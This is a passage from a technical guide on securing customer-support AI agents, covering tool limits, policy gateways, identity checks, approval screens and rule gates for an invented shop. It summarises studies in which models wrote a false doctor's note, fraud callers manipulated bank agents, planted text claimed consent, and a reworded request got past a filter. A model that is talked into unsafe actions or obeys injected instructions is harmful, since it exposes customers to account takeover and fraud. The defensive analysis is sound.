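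The improvement isn't uniform. In one scene, a student leaving nursing school in her final semester asks the model to be happy for her, and every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model tested withdrew its warnings. Many readers would call that kindness, as Parikh acknowledges. The scenes in which the user wanted a document the model should not write are closer to an account change. Most of the models that gave way in those scenes did so early. Of those that wrote a false doctor's note, 94% did so in their first reply. The user hadn't yet applied much pressure, so these failures mostly reflect a willingness to do the task at all. A test that only checks whether an agent changes its mind would miss them.

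Parikh's models had no tools, but the models in Huyut's bank did, and they stayed fairly steady under pressure. In half of the 3,120 conversations, the customer was in a hurry and threatened to move to another bank, and the agent's instructions added that the bank would judge it on customer satisfaction. Violations rose from 8.8% without this pressure to 9.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The customers didn't lie, and in both halves they objected once whenever the right answer was a refusal. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding impatience and a satisfaction target to a single objection, not how the models would handle a customer who kept objecting or lied.

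Most of the violations in that bank involved rules that required the model to count days, such as a 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, and had little to do with persuasion. The invented shop's refund limit is the same type of rule. The shop might therefore pay more late refunds because the model miscounts days than because customers persuade it, and resistance to pressure would not prevent the miscounting.

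The results are much worse when the caller is a fraudster. Pai and Xian (2026) built *FraudBench*, a set of 107 tasks in which a simulated caller tries to get a bank's agent to do something unsafe, such as changing contact details or moving money. The four models they compared behaved safely in 49.5% to 64.5% of the tasks. The scoring is strict. An agent could fail even if no money moved, either by missing a warning sign or by giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a human. The scores are also uncertain, because each task ran once and the same small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, both played the caller and judged the result. The tasks included no honest customers, so an agent that refused every caller might have scored well.

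The results varied by type of fraud. The agents did fairly well against open pressure, such as false authority, urgency and appeals to sympathy, staying safe in six to eight of the nine tasks. They did worst when the caller wanted to move other people's money through an account, and no model was safe in more than two of those nine tasks. They also struggled when a request looked acceptable by itself but something earlier in the conversation should have ruled it out. The agents were safe in four to nine of the 17 longest tasks of that type.

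An agent can therefore resist an insistent customer and still approve a polite request that it should have refused. At the invented shop, a caller might mention in passing that an account belongs to somebody else and later politely ask to change its delivery address. To refuse, the agent has to connect the request with the earlier admission, and an instruction to stand firm against pushy customers would not help it do that.

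## Choosing the agent's tools and limiting what each can touch

A customer can't talk an agent into using a tool it doesn't have, so the first design step is to decide which tools the agent gets and what each one can access. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call all of its tools at any time, whether or not the current task needs them.

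OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, calls this weakness excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three causes: tools that do too much, permissions that are too broad, and high-impact actions taken without approval. The weakness rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

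### Ranking the tools by harm

The company first lists every tool the agent can call, including any left over from development, and marks each as read or write. For each tool, it then asks what the worst plausible call would do, whether anyone could undo that call, and whether it could give someone control of the account. For the invented shop, the answers give the following ranking, from most to least dangerous.

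| Tool of the invented shop | Kind | Worst plausible result | Can the shop undo it? | Control of the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change e-mail address | write | A stranger receives the customer's notices and login resets | Only after working out who the real owner is | Yes |
| Send login reset | write | A stranger sets a new password | Only while nobody has used the link | Yes, if the wrong person reads the inbox |
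| Close account | write | The customer loses her account and order history | Only if the shop has kept the data | No |
| Look up account | read | A stranger learns where she lives | No | Indirectly, if the details help him pass an identity check |
| Change delivery address | write | A stranger receives her parcel | Until the parcel ships | No |
| Look up order | read | A stranger learns what she bought and where it is going | No | Indirectly, as with the account lookup |
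| Issue refund | write | The shop loses the price of an order | Rarely, since it would have to charge her again | No |
| Cancel order | write | She goes without the goods | Usually, by placing the order again | No |

A wrongful $20 refund costs the shop $20, and an impostor doesn't receive the money because the shop's policy returns it to the card that paid. A wrongful e-mail change can do more harm, even though it costs nothing at first and a single write can reverse it. Whoever controls the new address can get into the account and do anything the real customer can, including things the agent has no tool for, such as buying goods with a saved card. The shop's warnings may also go to the new address, so the customer may not find out for some time. When she complains, the shop's record will list the thief's address as the correct one for the account.

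The ranking in the middle of the table is more debatable. Both lookups rank above refunds because a home address can't be made private again once it has been disclosed, but a shop that loses a lot of money to refund fraud might reasonably reverse that order.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a similar rating of low, medium or high for each tool, based on read or write access, reversibility, the account permissions required and the money at stake. Its examples of actions that need human oversight are cancelling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments. These don't include changing a customer's e-mail address, so a team that worked only from them could easily treat that change as routine.

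### Ways to limit a tool

The surest way to keep an agent from misusing a tool is not to give it the tool. The invented shop could do this with account closure, since few customers need to close an account and they can do it on the website. The agent then couldn't close an account by mistake or under pressure, but customers who ask for this in the chat would have to use the website instead.

A company can't rely on the model to choose the weaker of two tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes attempts to correct this with prompt instructions and further training. A company can avoid depending on the model's choice by removing the stronger tool.

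When a tool can't be removed, the company can take the account number from the session identity. The model fills in some of a tool's values, and the developer's software can supply others that the model cannot set. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* includes a sample check that blocks a call if the user ID in it differs from the one in the session. The invented shop goes further and removes the account number from the values the model fills in, so the model can't name another customer's account. The model still supplies an order number, which the tool looks for only among that customer's orders.

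Limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's account prevents it from acting on the wrong account, whether because of a mistake, a persuasive impostor or a planted instruction. It doesn't help if a thief has logged in as the customer, or if the real customer wants something the policy forbids. It also prevents the agent from helping honest customers who are locked out, or a son who wants to manage his father's orders from his own login.

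Caps on amounts limit the damage from a bad tool call. Amazon Web Services' *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only one named user may operate, for refunds of "$500 or less". But the example's rule permits only amounts under $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. Companies should therefore test each cap at its exact value.

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total, because an agent can issue many small ones. The shop also needs a limit on refunds per account over a period such as a month. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls is one of the field's two main unsolved problems. OWASP lists limits on frequency as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it. On Instagram, a limit on resets per account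 would have achieved little, because one wrongful reset was enough to take over an account. A limit across all accounts might have slowed the attackers, but it would also have delayed honest customers on busy days. Caps on refund amounts delay honest customers too, such as someone whose $900 oven arrives broken and who has to wait for a member of staff.

Limiting which fields a tool can write keeps routine changes separate from dangerous ones. A single tool that updates any part of a customer's record is easier to build, but the agent could change an e-mail address when it was supposed to correct a street name. The invented shop's delivery tool can write only the address lines of one unshipped order. Using narrow tools means developers have more of them to maintain and the model has more to choose from. OpenAI reports that some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle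 with fewer than 10 overlapping ones, so each of the shop's tools should have a clearly different purpose.

Read tools should return only the data the agent needs. The invented shop's order lookup can return the items, the status and the delivery date, but leave out the text of the gift note. This protects the customer's privacy and prevents indirect prompt injection through the note, because the model never receives its text. However, the agent can't read the note back to a customer who wants to check it, and might tell her there isn't one unless the lookup reports that a note exists.

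### Where to enforce a limit

A model may not follow its prompt, so software must enforce any limits. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) enforce a demonstration agent's maximum refund outside the model. However, their sample rule only searches a database command for "149.00", the price of the demonstration order. A real shop would have to compare the refund with its trusted record of what the customer paid.

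Companies can enforce limits in the tool's code, in a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or in the system that holds the records. A check in the tool's code can look up whatever it needs, but every developer has to remember to include it. A gateway keeps the rules for all tools in one place. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway whose rules a security team can change without touching the agent's code. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, according to AWS.

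A gateway covers only the calls that go through it, and it may lack information missing from those calls. For example, a refund request might contain an order number and an amount but not what the customer paid. Rules that depend on an order's status or history also need information from outside the call.

Enforcing limits in the records system covers every way of making a change, as a check inside Instagram's reset service would have done. This works only if each request identifies the user the agent is serving. If every tool connects with the same master credential, requests for different users look the same, and a bug in one tool can expose every customer. Google describes an alternative in which the tool connects with the user's own permissions, so the agent can do only what that user could. Even those permissions are often too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*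 gives the example of a common type of access token for GitHub, a site that hosts software code. That token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, on every project the user can reach.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues combine several of these limits in a design they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, August 2026). They work for Redpanda Data, a software vendor with its own production version of the design, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

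This design places a boundary between the agent and the company's systems to check both the agent's calls and the systems' responses. The boundary can permit a call, deny it or hold it for an outside decision. It can also narrow the request, for example by lowering the number of records. When the response comes back, the boundary can remove records or fields and mask sensitive text before passing the rest to the model. The platform identifies the calling agent to the boundary, so the agent can't claim to be one with wider permissions. The boundary must also check calls to any tool that is hidden from the agent but that the software would still run.

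Two policies govern each call. The data's owner sets the maximum grant, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it. In symbols,

T(owner and agent policies) ⊆ T(owner policy alone),

where T is the set of exchanges that the policies allow. This holds because the boundary always combines restrictions in the stricter direction, taking the lower of two limits and only the fields that both policies allow.

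Suppose a shop's data owner lets agents read the items, status and address of up to 20 orders at a time. The returns agent's policy lists items, status and card number, for up to five orders. The agent gets only what both allow, which is the items and status of up to five orders. It can't read the card number because the owner never granted it, so a careless agent developer can't widen access beyond what the owner allows. This doesn't protect against an owner who grants too much.

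Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on mock copies of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles support requests inside companies. They wrote 71 tasks and ran them on four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini), for 3,621 trials in all. They mainly compared agents that had six data-handling rules in their prompt with agents that had the same rules plus the boundary.

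| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the task asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

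The prompt rules made the agents' answers more discreet but did little to change what the agents read or did. The boundary outperformed the prompt rules by 41.2 percentage points when each group of similar tasks counted equally (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). On 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs without the boundary and 2 of 227 runs with it, but it did not know the policy and did not attack the boundary's own software.

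In tests on Sonnet, limits on whole records prevented failure in only 46.7% of trials, because a record the agent was allowed to see could contain a field it wasn't allowed to see. Removing fields raised the figure to 69.4%. Masking other fields and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking sensitive patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%.

Completed tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but this drop doesn't measure the false refusal rate, because the boundary was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary customers.

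Most of the failures the boundary prevented involved reading data, so the evidence is weaker for agents that change accounts. The tests did not include cumulative limits or held calls that go ahead once a human approves them, and a refund agent is likely to need both. The boundary also cannot stop every inference. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden e-mail address from a person's name and the company's usual address format.

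### Allow, deny, require approval or transform

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a similar gate with four possible outcomes. The examples in the table come from the invented shop.

| Outcome | Example | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | A $20 refund within the time limit | None |
| Deny | A refund 40 days after delivery | She needs another route if the rule or the record is wrong |
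| Require approval | A $900 refund for a broken oven | She waits for a member of staff |
| Transform | An order lookup with the gift note removed | The agent may give an incomplete answer |

Transforming a request works better for lookups than for changes. If the gate lowered an $80 refund to $50, the agent might still promise the customer $80. Millstone and colleagues warn that a company that alters a change this way must show the alteration to the user responsible. It would be simpler to deny the refund and let the agent propose a new amount.

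To decide when a call needs approval, Sigdel and Baral add up three risk scores,

R = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(arguments) + w_c · r(context),

where each w is a weight, and require approval when R reaches a set threshold. A sum has a drawback for account changes. A wrongful e-mail change has ordinary-looking arguments, so low scores for arguments and context could keep the total under the threshold. The tool's own score would have to be high enough to reach it alone.

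Their test used no language model. They replayed sequences of software development calls, such as writing files and running commands, and made some of them unsafe. They did 225 runs, 45 at each of five levels of strictness. Checking that calls were well formed blocked none of the unsafe calls, and adding lists of permitted tools still blocked none. Adding limits on arguments and on the number and cost of calls blocked 59.7%. Adding approvals and the masking of secrets raised this to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

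Task success fell from 35.6% with no controls to 13.3% with the limits and 6.7% at the strictest level. Success was low even with no controls, partly because the researchers also simulated faults such as timeouts. The strictest level produced only 0.022 approvals per task, or one in 45 runs, so the study provides almost no evidence about approval. Its results suggest that choosing the right tools achieves little if the agent can run them with any values, though the figures don't predict how a support agent would perform.

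The two designs also differ in what they return to the agent after a denial. Sigdel and Baral's gate returns a reason and a hint for fixing the call, while Millstone and colleagues' boundary returns only a failure, to avoid revealing the policy. When the invented shop denies a refund outside the 30-day limit, it can safely give the reason, since customers can read the limit on its returns page. It has more reason to withhold an explanation when it blocks an e-mail change, because an impostor could use the explanation to prepare another attempt.

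## Verifying the customer and confirming the change

Limits on an agent's tools keep it inside one account, but they don't establish whether the person in the chat should be changing that account. Before the invented shop changes an e-mail address, for example, it must check whether the person is the account holder, whether she wants this exact change, and whether a member of staff should approve it.

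A chat can blur the line between verifying the customer and confirming the change. If somebody types "yes, it's my account, go ahead", a model may treat that message as enough for both. Each needs separate evidence, because even good evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the account holder? | A login that the company's software has checked | She may not have asked for this change |
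| Does she want this exact change? | Her approval of the exact details, on a screen the model can't write to | The policy may forbid it, or a fraudster may have talked her into it |
| Should a member of staff approve it? | A decision by an employee who can see the records | The employee may not have looked |

### Logins, codes and passkeys

Most customers prove who they are with a password, a one-time code, or both. A one-time code is a short number sent by text or e-mail, or generated by an app on the customer's phone. It shows that the person logging in has the phone or can read the inbox. A weakness of both passwords and codes is that the customer can give them to someone else. For example, a fraudster can pretend to be the shop, ask the customer to read out a code, and then use it.

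Passkeys remove most of that risk. The customer's device holds a private key, and the shop holds the matching public key. At login, the shop sends a random challenge. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge, and the shop checks the signature. The browser ties the passkey to the shop's web address, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can use, and the customer has no code to read out.

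NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency wrote for federal systems, sort logins into three levels of assurance. Level 1 requires one factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two different factors, and level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device. Many passkeys can't reach level 3 because they sync between a customer's devices, which copies the key. A shop doesn't have to follow these guidelines and has little need for level 3, but it can use the levels to decide when a riskier account change requires stronger proof.

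Customers should prove their identity on the login page, not in the chat. Asking for verification codes in the chat gets customers used to giving them to strangers, and it puts the codes in text that the model reads and the company may store. The model needs only the result of the check, which the login system can supply as a trusted record.

The person using a logged-in session may also no longer be the customer. She may have walked away from a shared computer, or a thief may have copied the secret that keeps her session open. NIST warns that a service must not take an access token, the credential that lets software act for a user, as a sign on its own that the user is present, because it can stay valid long after she has left. An agent using such a token therefore can't rely on it to show who is typing.

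Step-up authentication, an extra proof of identity required before a risky action, deals with this. The invented shop can let a customer look up an order using a login from earlier that day but ask her to log in again before it changes her e-mail address. NIST recommends letting account holders update the addresses that receive security notices after they log in at level 2, or at level 1 if the account supports nothing stronger. Its rule for adding a passkey or other login method is similar. An address that can receive login resets works much like a login method, so the shop should ask for the strongest login the account supports.

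### What a code sent to a new address proves

Suppose a customer asks the shop to change her e-mail address, and the shop sends a code to the new one. Entering the code shows that she can read the new inbox and that the address is spelled correctly. It doesn't show that she owns the account, because an impostor who supplied an address he controls would also pass.

The check is still worth making. NIST requires it before a company starts using a new recovery address, because a customer who mistypes her address could otherwise lock herself out or send her login resets to a stranger. But the company must also require proof from something already tied to the account, such as a passkey or the phone number on file. Meta's reset tool did not require that proof.

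A code sent to the old email address is better evidence, but it proves only that someone can read that inbox now, and that person could be a thief who has broken into it. The real customer may also be unable to receive the code, because she may be changing her address after losing access to the old one.

### When the customer can't log in

A customer who forgets her password but still has a passkey can log in with it and set a new password. Account recovery begins when she has lost what she needs to log in at the required level. NIST recognises four general methods of recovery and requires a company to support at least one.

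| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The company issues a long random code in advance, and the customer keeps it offline | She has lost it or never saved it |
| Issued recovery code | The company sends a code to an address she registered earlier | She has lost that address too |
| Recovery contact | The company sends a code to somebody she named earlier | She named nobody, or they have fallen out |
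| Repeated identity check | She shows identity evidence again, such as a passport | The company never checked her identity in the first place |

Issued codes must expire within 10 minutes if sent by text or phone call, 24 hours if sent by e-mail, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. A recovery contact may get an extra day to pass the code on.

How much proof the customer must give depends on how well the account was protected before. One code is enough if the account only ever had one factor. If it had two, the customer must supply two codes obtained by different methods, supply one code plus a factor she still has, or repeat the identity check. Otherwise, a thief with a single code could bypass the second factor by claiming to have lost it.

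The invented shop has never checked its customers' identity documents, so it can't repeat an identity check to recover an account. Its customers depend on the codes and contacts they set up earlier. NIST tells companies to let each customer register at least two recovery addresses and to encourage customers to keep two separate ways of logging in. A company may also add another recovery method, such as talking to a support agent, if it bases the method on a risk analysis and documents it. Using a chat to decide who gets an account back seems to fall under that rule.

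Some customers will fail every verification method. IDPro, a professional body for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, which lets users register several devices and a backup code. A user who loses all of these and the password loses the account for good. IDPro doesn't call this a mistake, because the right balance depends on the threats a site faces. Losing a discussion account is different from losing one that holds store credit or an order on its way.

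Requests that protect an account can require less proof. Under NIST's rules, a customer needs only one factor to report a lost or stolen means of login, and the company can suspend it until she logs in with a valid one. NIST reasons that leaving a compromised login active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. The invented shop's agent could likewise freeze all changes to an account on fairly weak evidence. An impostor could use the freeze to inconvenience the customer, but it wouldn't get him into the account.

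### Telephone companies and human help desks

Telephone companies have dealt with impostors for years. A thief who persuades a phone company to move a customer's number to his own SIM card receives the customer's text messages, including one-time codes. US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, published in *Privacy of Customer Information* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), restrict how a phone company can verify a customer when setting up a password. It can't rely on account information or on "readily available biographical information", which includes a home address, a date of birth, a mother's maiden name and the last four digits of a social security number. The name and zip code that τ-bench's simulated shop accepts as proof would fall well short of this standard.

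The rules on SIM changes also exclude recent payments and call records as proof of identity. They require phone companies to review their verification methods at least once a year and to keep employees from seeing a caller's protected data until the caller passes the identity check.

The FCC (2023) adopted these rules along with a duty to tell customers immediately about any request for a SIM change, but delayed several parts indefinitely. In the text of 4 June 2026, those parts were blank and companies did not yet have to comply with the SIM paragraph. The commission can end that suspension by setting a date, so a company that relies on the rules should check whether it has done so. The older rules on passwords and notice of account changes are not suspended.

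Evidence that stricter checks work is thin. T-Mobile reported that successful SIM swaps had fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (November 2026). The company credited the drop partly to identity checks and partly to optional locks on SIM changes and number transfers. The figure is self-reported and doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the locks.

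Those rules exist largely because human staff can be fooled too. In July 2025, Clorox, a maker of household goods, sued its contractor Cognizant in California for about $380 million in damages. It alleged that Cognizant's help-desk workers had given a caller employees' passwords in 2023 without checking who he was. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage its cybersecurity.

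If Clorox's account is right, the failure resembles Instagram's, except that a human worker made the mistake instead of software. A careless help desk lets in fewer intruders than a faulty tool can, because each worker takes one call at a time, but a single call can be very expensive if it opens a whole company's network. The FCC's rule about hiding customer data suits both cases, because software can block a worker or a model from accessing an account until the login system has confirmed the customer's identity.

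### Why a typed "yes" is weak

Once the invented shop knows who the customer is, it still has to know what she wants. Its policy requires confirmation before any change, and the simplest way to get it is to ask in the chat. However, a typed "yes" isn't attached to any particular tool call, and only the model's reading of the conversation connects the two. If the agent asks "Shall I update your address?", the customer might say "yes" meaning her delivery address while the model prepares a change of e-mail address. Or she might mean her e-mail address, but the model has dropped a letter from it. A planted instruction can also distort the model's reading by stating that she has already agreed.

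Sankar and colleagues describe a stronger form of confirmation, in which the customer approves the change on a trusted screen. The gate accepts that approval as evidence of consent but does not accept the model's output as evidence. The approval covers one exact proposal and one specific state of the company's records. It can expire, the customer can revoke it, and it works only once.

If a customer at the invented shop approves a $20 refund and the model then requests $200, the call doesn't match the approval, so the gate blocks it. If she approves a cancellation and the parcel ships a minute later, the records have changed and the shop has to ask again. An expiry time stops someone who finds her laptop unlocked at night from using an approval she gave that morning. Limiting each approval to one use stops a repeated call from paying the refund twice. Sankar and colleagues' gate also records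 each permitted call before it runs, so if the connection drops halfway, the agent can't repeat a single-use action while nobody knows whether the first attempt went through.

Ordinary software has to build the approval screen from the proposed tool call, because text written by the model could contain the same mistake as the chat. The screen can appear inside the chat window, as long as the model can't change the wording or press the button. For an e-mail change, it should show the full new address and a notice that login resets will go there. Customers on a voice call have no screen, so the company would have to send the approval request to an app or by text, which delays the call and excludes people who have neither.

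Such a screen works best against a model's mistakes and planted instructions. It does little against a thief who already has the session, because he will press the button himself, or against a fraudster who has coached the customer. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate with simulated customers, so their results don't show how carefully real people would read the screen. Customers who have to approve trivial changes will probably learn to press the button without reading, so the invented shop uses the screen only for write tools.

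### Notice, waiting and undo

Identity checks sometimes let the wrong person through, and the real owner is best placed to notice. Both sets of rules therefore require companies to send a warning to contact details they already had. NIST requires companies to support at least two notification addresses per account. After an account recovery, the company must send the warning to every address except postal ones. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the company must also send the warning to a postal address. Otherwise, a thief who had taken over the non-postal address would receive both the code and the warning. The warning must also explain what to do if the recipient didn't make the request.

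The FCC requires phone companies to notify a customer immediately when a password, an online account or an address of record changes. The notice must not go to the new details or reveal what they are. The eCFR defines an "address of record" as one that the company has linked to the account for at least 30 days. Without the 30-day requirement, a thief could replace one contact detail today and another tomorrow, so that the second warning reached only him. A shop can copy the rule by sending warnings to every address it has held in the past 30 days, including any since removed. The FCC also allows notice by text to the customer's phone number, but this is less useful after a SIM swap because the thief may receive the text.

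A warning helps only if the owner can act on it in time. With a waiting period, the invented shop accepts the request, sends the warnings and makes the change some days later if nobody objects. NIST notes that recovery may involve long waits but prescribes no length. An owner who is asleep would miss a one-hour window. A two-week wait would protect people on holiday but annoy nearly everyone else. When a customer has just logged in with a passkey, fraud is unlikely enough that the shop makes the change at once and relies on being able to undo it.

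To make an e-mail change reversible, the shop keeps the old address on file and lets the owner restore it. Restoring the address can't take back what a thief has read or recover goods he has already received, so the shop also blocks purchases with saved cards for a day after the change. Some customers change their address because a thief has taken over their old inbox. The thief would then receive the warning and could use its link to reverse the change. A safer link freezes the account and starts a new identity check instead of reversing the change immediately.

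### When a member of staff decides

Staff approval serves a different purpose from the customer's own confirmation. A customer can prove who she is and confirm that she wants a $900 refund for a broken oven, but the shop may still want an employee to review the claim before paying.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes how IBM built such a pause into CUGA, an open-source agent for business tasks. CUGA acts by writing short programs that call tools. The policy system scans each program for tools on a list of sensitive ones, and if it finds any, the agent stops until it gets explicit approval. In a demonstration, a separate filter blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database. The researchers then simulated a reworded request that got past the filter. The agent wrote code to delete a database, but the approval step stopped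 the code from running. It caught the deletion because it checks the tools in the program rather than the wording of the request.

A company can also configure CUGA to approve calls automatically. The pause then provides no check, so the company should record who approved each call and treat an unanswered request as a refusal.

The published results don't measure the value of approval. Shlomov and colleagues tested their whole policy system with three models on 53 tasks in insurance support and back-office work. Task completion rates rose by 15 to 37.7 percentage points. In a closer study of the back-office tasks, the researchers credited the gains to clearer procedures, better tool descriptions and refusals of unsupported questions. They don't report how often human reviewers caught or approved bad actions.

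Hospitals provide older evidence about people who review many warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were correct because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient, so the range isn't an error rate. Findings about doctors prescribing drugs also may not apply to shop employees approving refunds. Still, the review shows that dismissing warnings can become routine when most of them don't matter.

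An employee who reviews account changes could easily look accurate while catching no fraud. Suppose a shop sends her 200 changes a day, one of which is fraudulent. If she approved everything, she would be right 99.5% of the time and finish sooner than a colleague who checked. The shop should send her only a few cases, such as large refunds and disputed account recoveries, and show her the records and the exact tool call the agent proposes. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may approve the agent's mistake. The shop also shouldn't let her waive an identity check, or persuading staff will become the easiest way for a fraudster to get into an account.

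### One e-mail change at the invented shop

A customer of the invented shop has changed internet provider and wants a new e-mail address on her account. She is logged in, has a passkey and has a phone number on file. The shop's time limits here are also invented.

1. She asks in the chat, and the model proposes a call to change the address. The gate holds the call, because this tool needs a fresh login and an approval.
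2. The shop's login page opens and asks for her passkey. The model learns only that the check succeeded.
3. The shop sends a code to the new address, and she enters it on the same page. The shop now knows that she can read the new inbox.
4. A screen shows the new address, with a note that login resets will go there. She has 10 minutes to approve. She does, and the software makes exactly that change, once.
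5. The shop sends a warning to her old address and a text to her phone, without naming the new address. It keeps the old one on file for 30 days in case she disputes the change.

This takes her a few minutes, whereas it would take a few seconds if the agent accepted what she said without checking. She also can't buy anything with her saved card until the next day.

If she has already lost the old inbox but her passkey still works, she can follow the same steps, since none of them requires that inbox. She won't see the warning sent there, so only the text message could alert her if somebody else had made the request. The shop therefore waits three days before making the change. In the meantime, she gets delivery updates by text and can't receive a login reset by e-mail.

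If she has no passkey and has forgotten her password, she can't log in, because login resets go to the inbox she can no longer use. Without a session identity, the agent can't view or change her account and can only start the recovery process. The shop texts a code to the phone number she registered two years ago, which is enough under NIST's rules for an account that has only ever had a password. A thief who has taken over her phone number could also receive the code, so the shop sends its warnings and waits seven days.

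That security wait can cost her a refund. Suppose a lamp arrives broken and she contacts the shop 27 days after delivery. If she gets back into her account on day 34, she has missed the 30-day refund limit, even though she asked in time. The shop can prevent this by counting the days from delivery to the date she started recovery, which is in its records.

If her phone number has changed too, she has nothing left that the shop can check. She can give her order number, her home address and the last digits of her card, and an employee may well believe her, but a former partner or somebody who has found an old parcel label might know much of the same. The shop refuses her request, and she has to open a new account without her order history or store credit. The shop could have made this less likely by asking her to register a second recovery address while she could still log in.

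## Turning written policy into code that checks each tool call

A fresh login shows who the customer is, and an approval screen shows what she wants. The gate then checks whether company policy allows the change before the tool call runs. It uses records rather than the customer's arguments, so she can't change the result by persisting. But someone first has to translate the written policy into rules that software can evaluate, and it's easy to make mistakes in the translation.

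### One refund through the gate

Sankar and colleagues designed their gate, LeanGuard, so that the model proposes tool calls as it would without one. The gate intercepts each call, takes a snapshot of the company's records, and works out the facts its rules need, such as who owns an order. It also keeps a log of earlier calls and approvals. It doesn't accept the model's writing or text inside a tool result as fact, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed doesn't affect the decision. The gate then evaluates its rules and either lets the call run or returns it with a reason.

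A permit is a rule that places a call among the things the agent may do at all. A requirement is a condition that the call must also meet, and a prohibition blocks the call outright. In symbols,

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ E,

where the p's, r's and f's are the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call, and E is true if the gate could evaluate all of them without an error. In words, the call runs only if it has at least one permit, meets every requirement, falls under no prohibition, and lacks no evidence. If nobody has written a permit for a tool, the first bracket is false and the tool stays blocked.

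Suppose a customer of the example shop wants a refund for a $40 lamp that arrived 12 days ago. The model proposes a $40 refund to the card she paid with, but she has not yet approved anything.

| Rule of the invented shop | Kind | Trusted record | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may refund a logged-in customer | Permit | Session identity | Holds | Holds |
| The order is hers | Requirement | Order record | Met | Met |
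| It arrived no more than 30 days ago | Requirement | Delivery date | Met | Met |
| The money goes to the card that paid | Requirement | Payment record | Met | Met |
| The amount is no more than she paid, less earlier refunds | Requirement | Payment record | Met | Met |
| She has approved this exact refund | Requirement | Approval record | Not met | Met |
| Her account is frozen | Prohibition | Account record | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
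| **Result** | | | **Denied** | **Allowed** |

The gate denies the first call and returns the name of the rule that failed, with a hint to get her approval. The shop's software shows her the approval screen, and she presses the button. When the model proposes the same call again, every part of the formula is true.

If the courier never reported the delivery, a careless program might find no delivery date more than 30 days ago and issue the refund. LeanGuard treats a missing or malformed record as an error, which makes E false and blocks the refund. This is a false refusal if the lamp arrived 12 days ago, so the shop also needs a way to pass such cases to its staff.

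Rules can also check the log for what was true at the previous relevant event, whether something has ever happened, or whether a condition has held ever since some other event. A rule can limit the check to one order, one customer or a period of time, so the invented shop can require the agent to have looked up the specific order before refunding it. Checking the log can also reveal when calls that each pass inspection break a policy together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists four forms of this failure, including running totals that exceed a limit.

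### What LeanGuard blocked

Sankar and colleagues wrote rules for the three settings of τ²-bench in Lean, a programming language also used to check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the 45 rules from the benchmark's policy text, and people corrected them. The table shows what was wrong with the 1,702 blocked calls from the five Qwen models. Some calls appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Calls | Example |
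|---|---|---|
| No authority | 572 | The customer had not confirmed the change |
| Invalid call | 551 | A telecom agent tried to operate the customer's own phone |
| Missing earlier step | 411 | The agent acted before identifying the customer |
| Forbidden by the policy | 313 | The airline's rules did not allow the cancellation |
| Record in the wrong state | 157 | The customer wanted to return an order that had not arrived |

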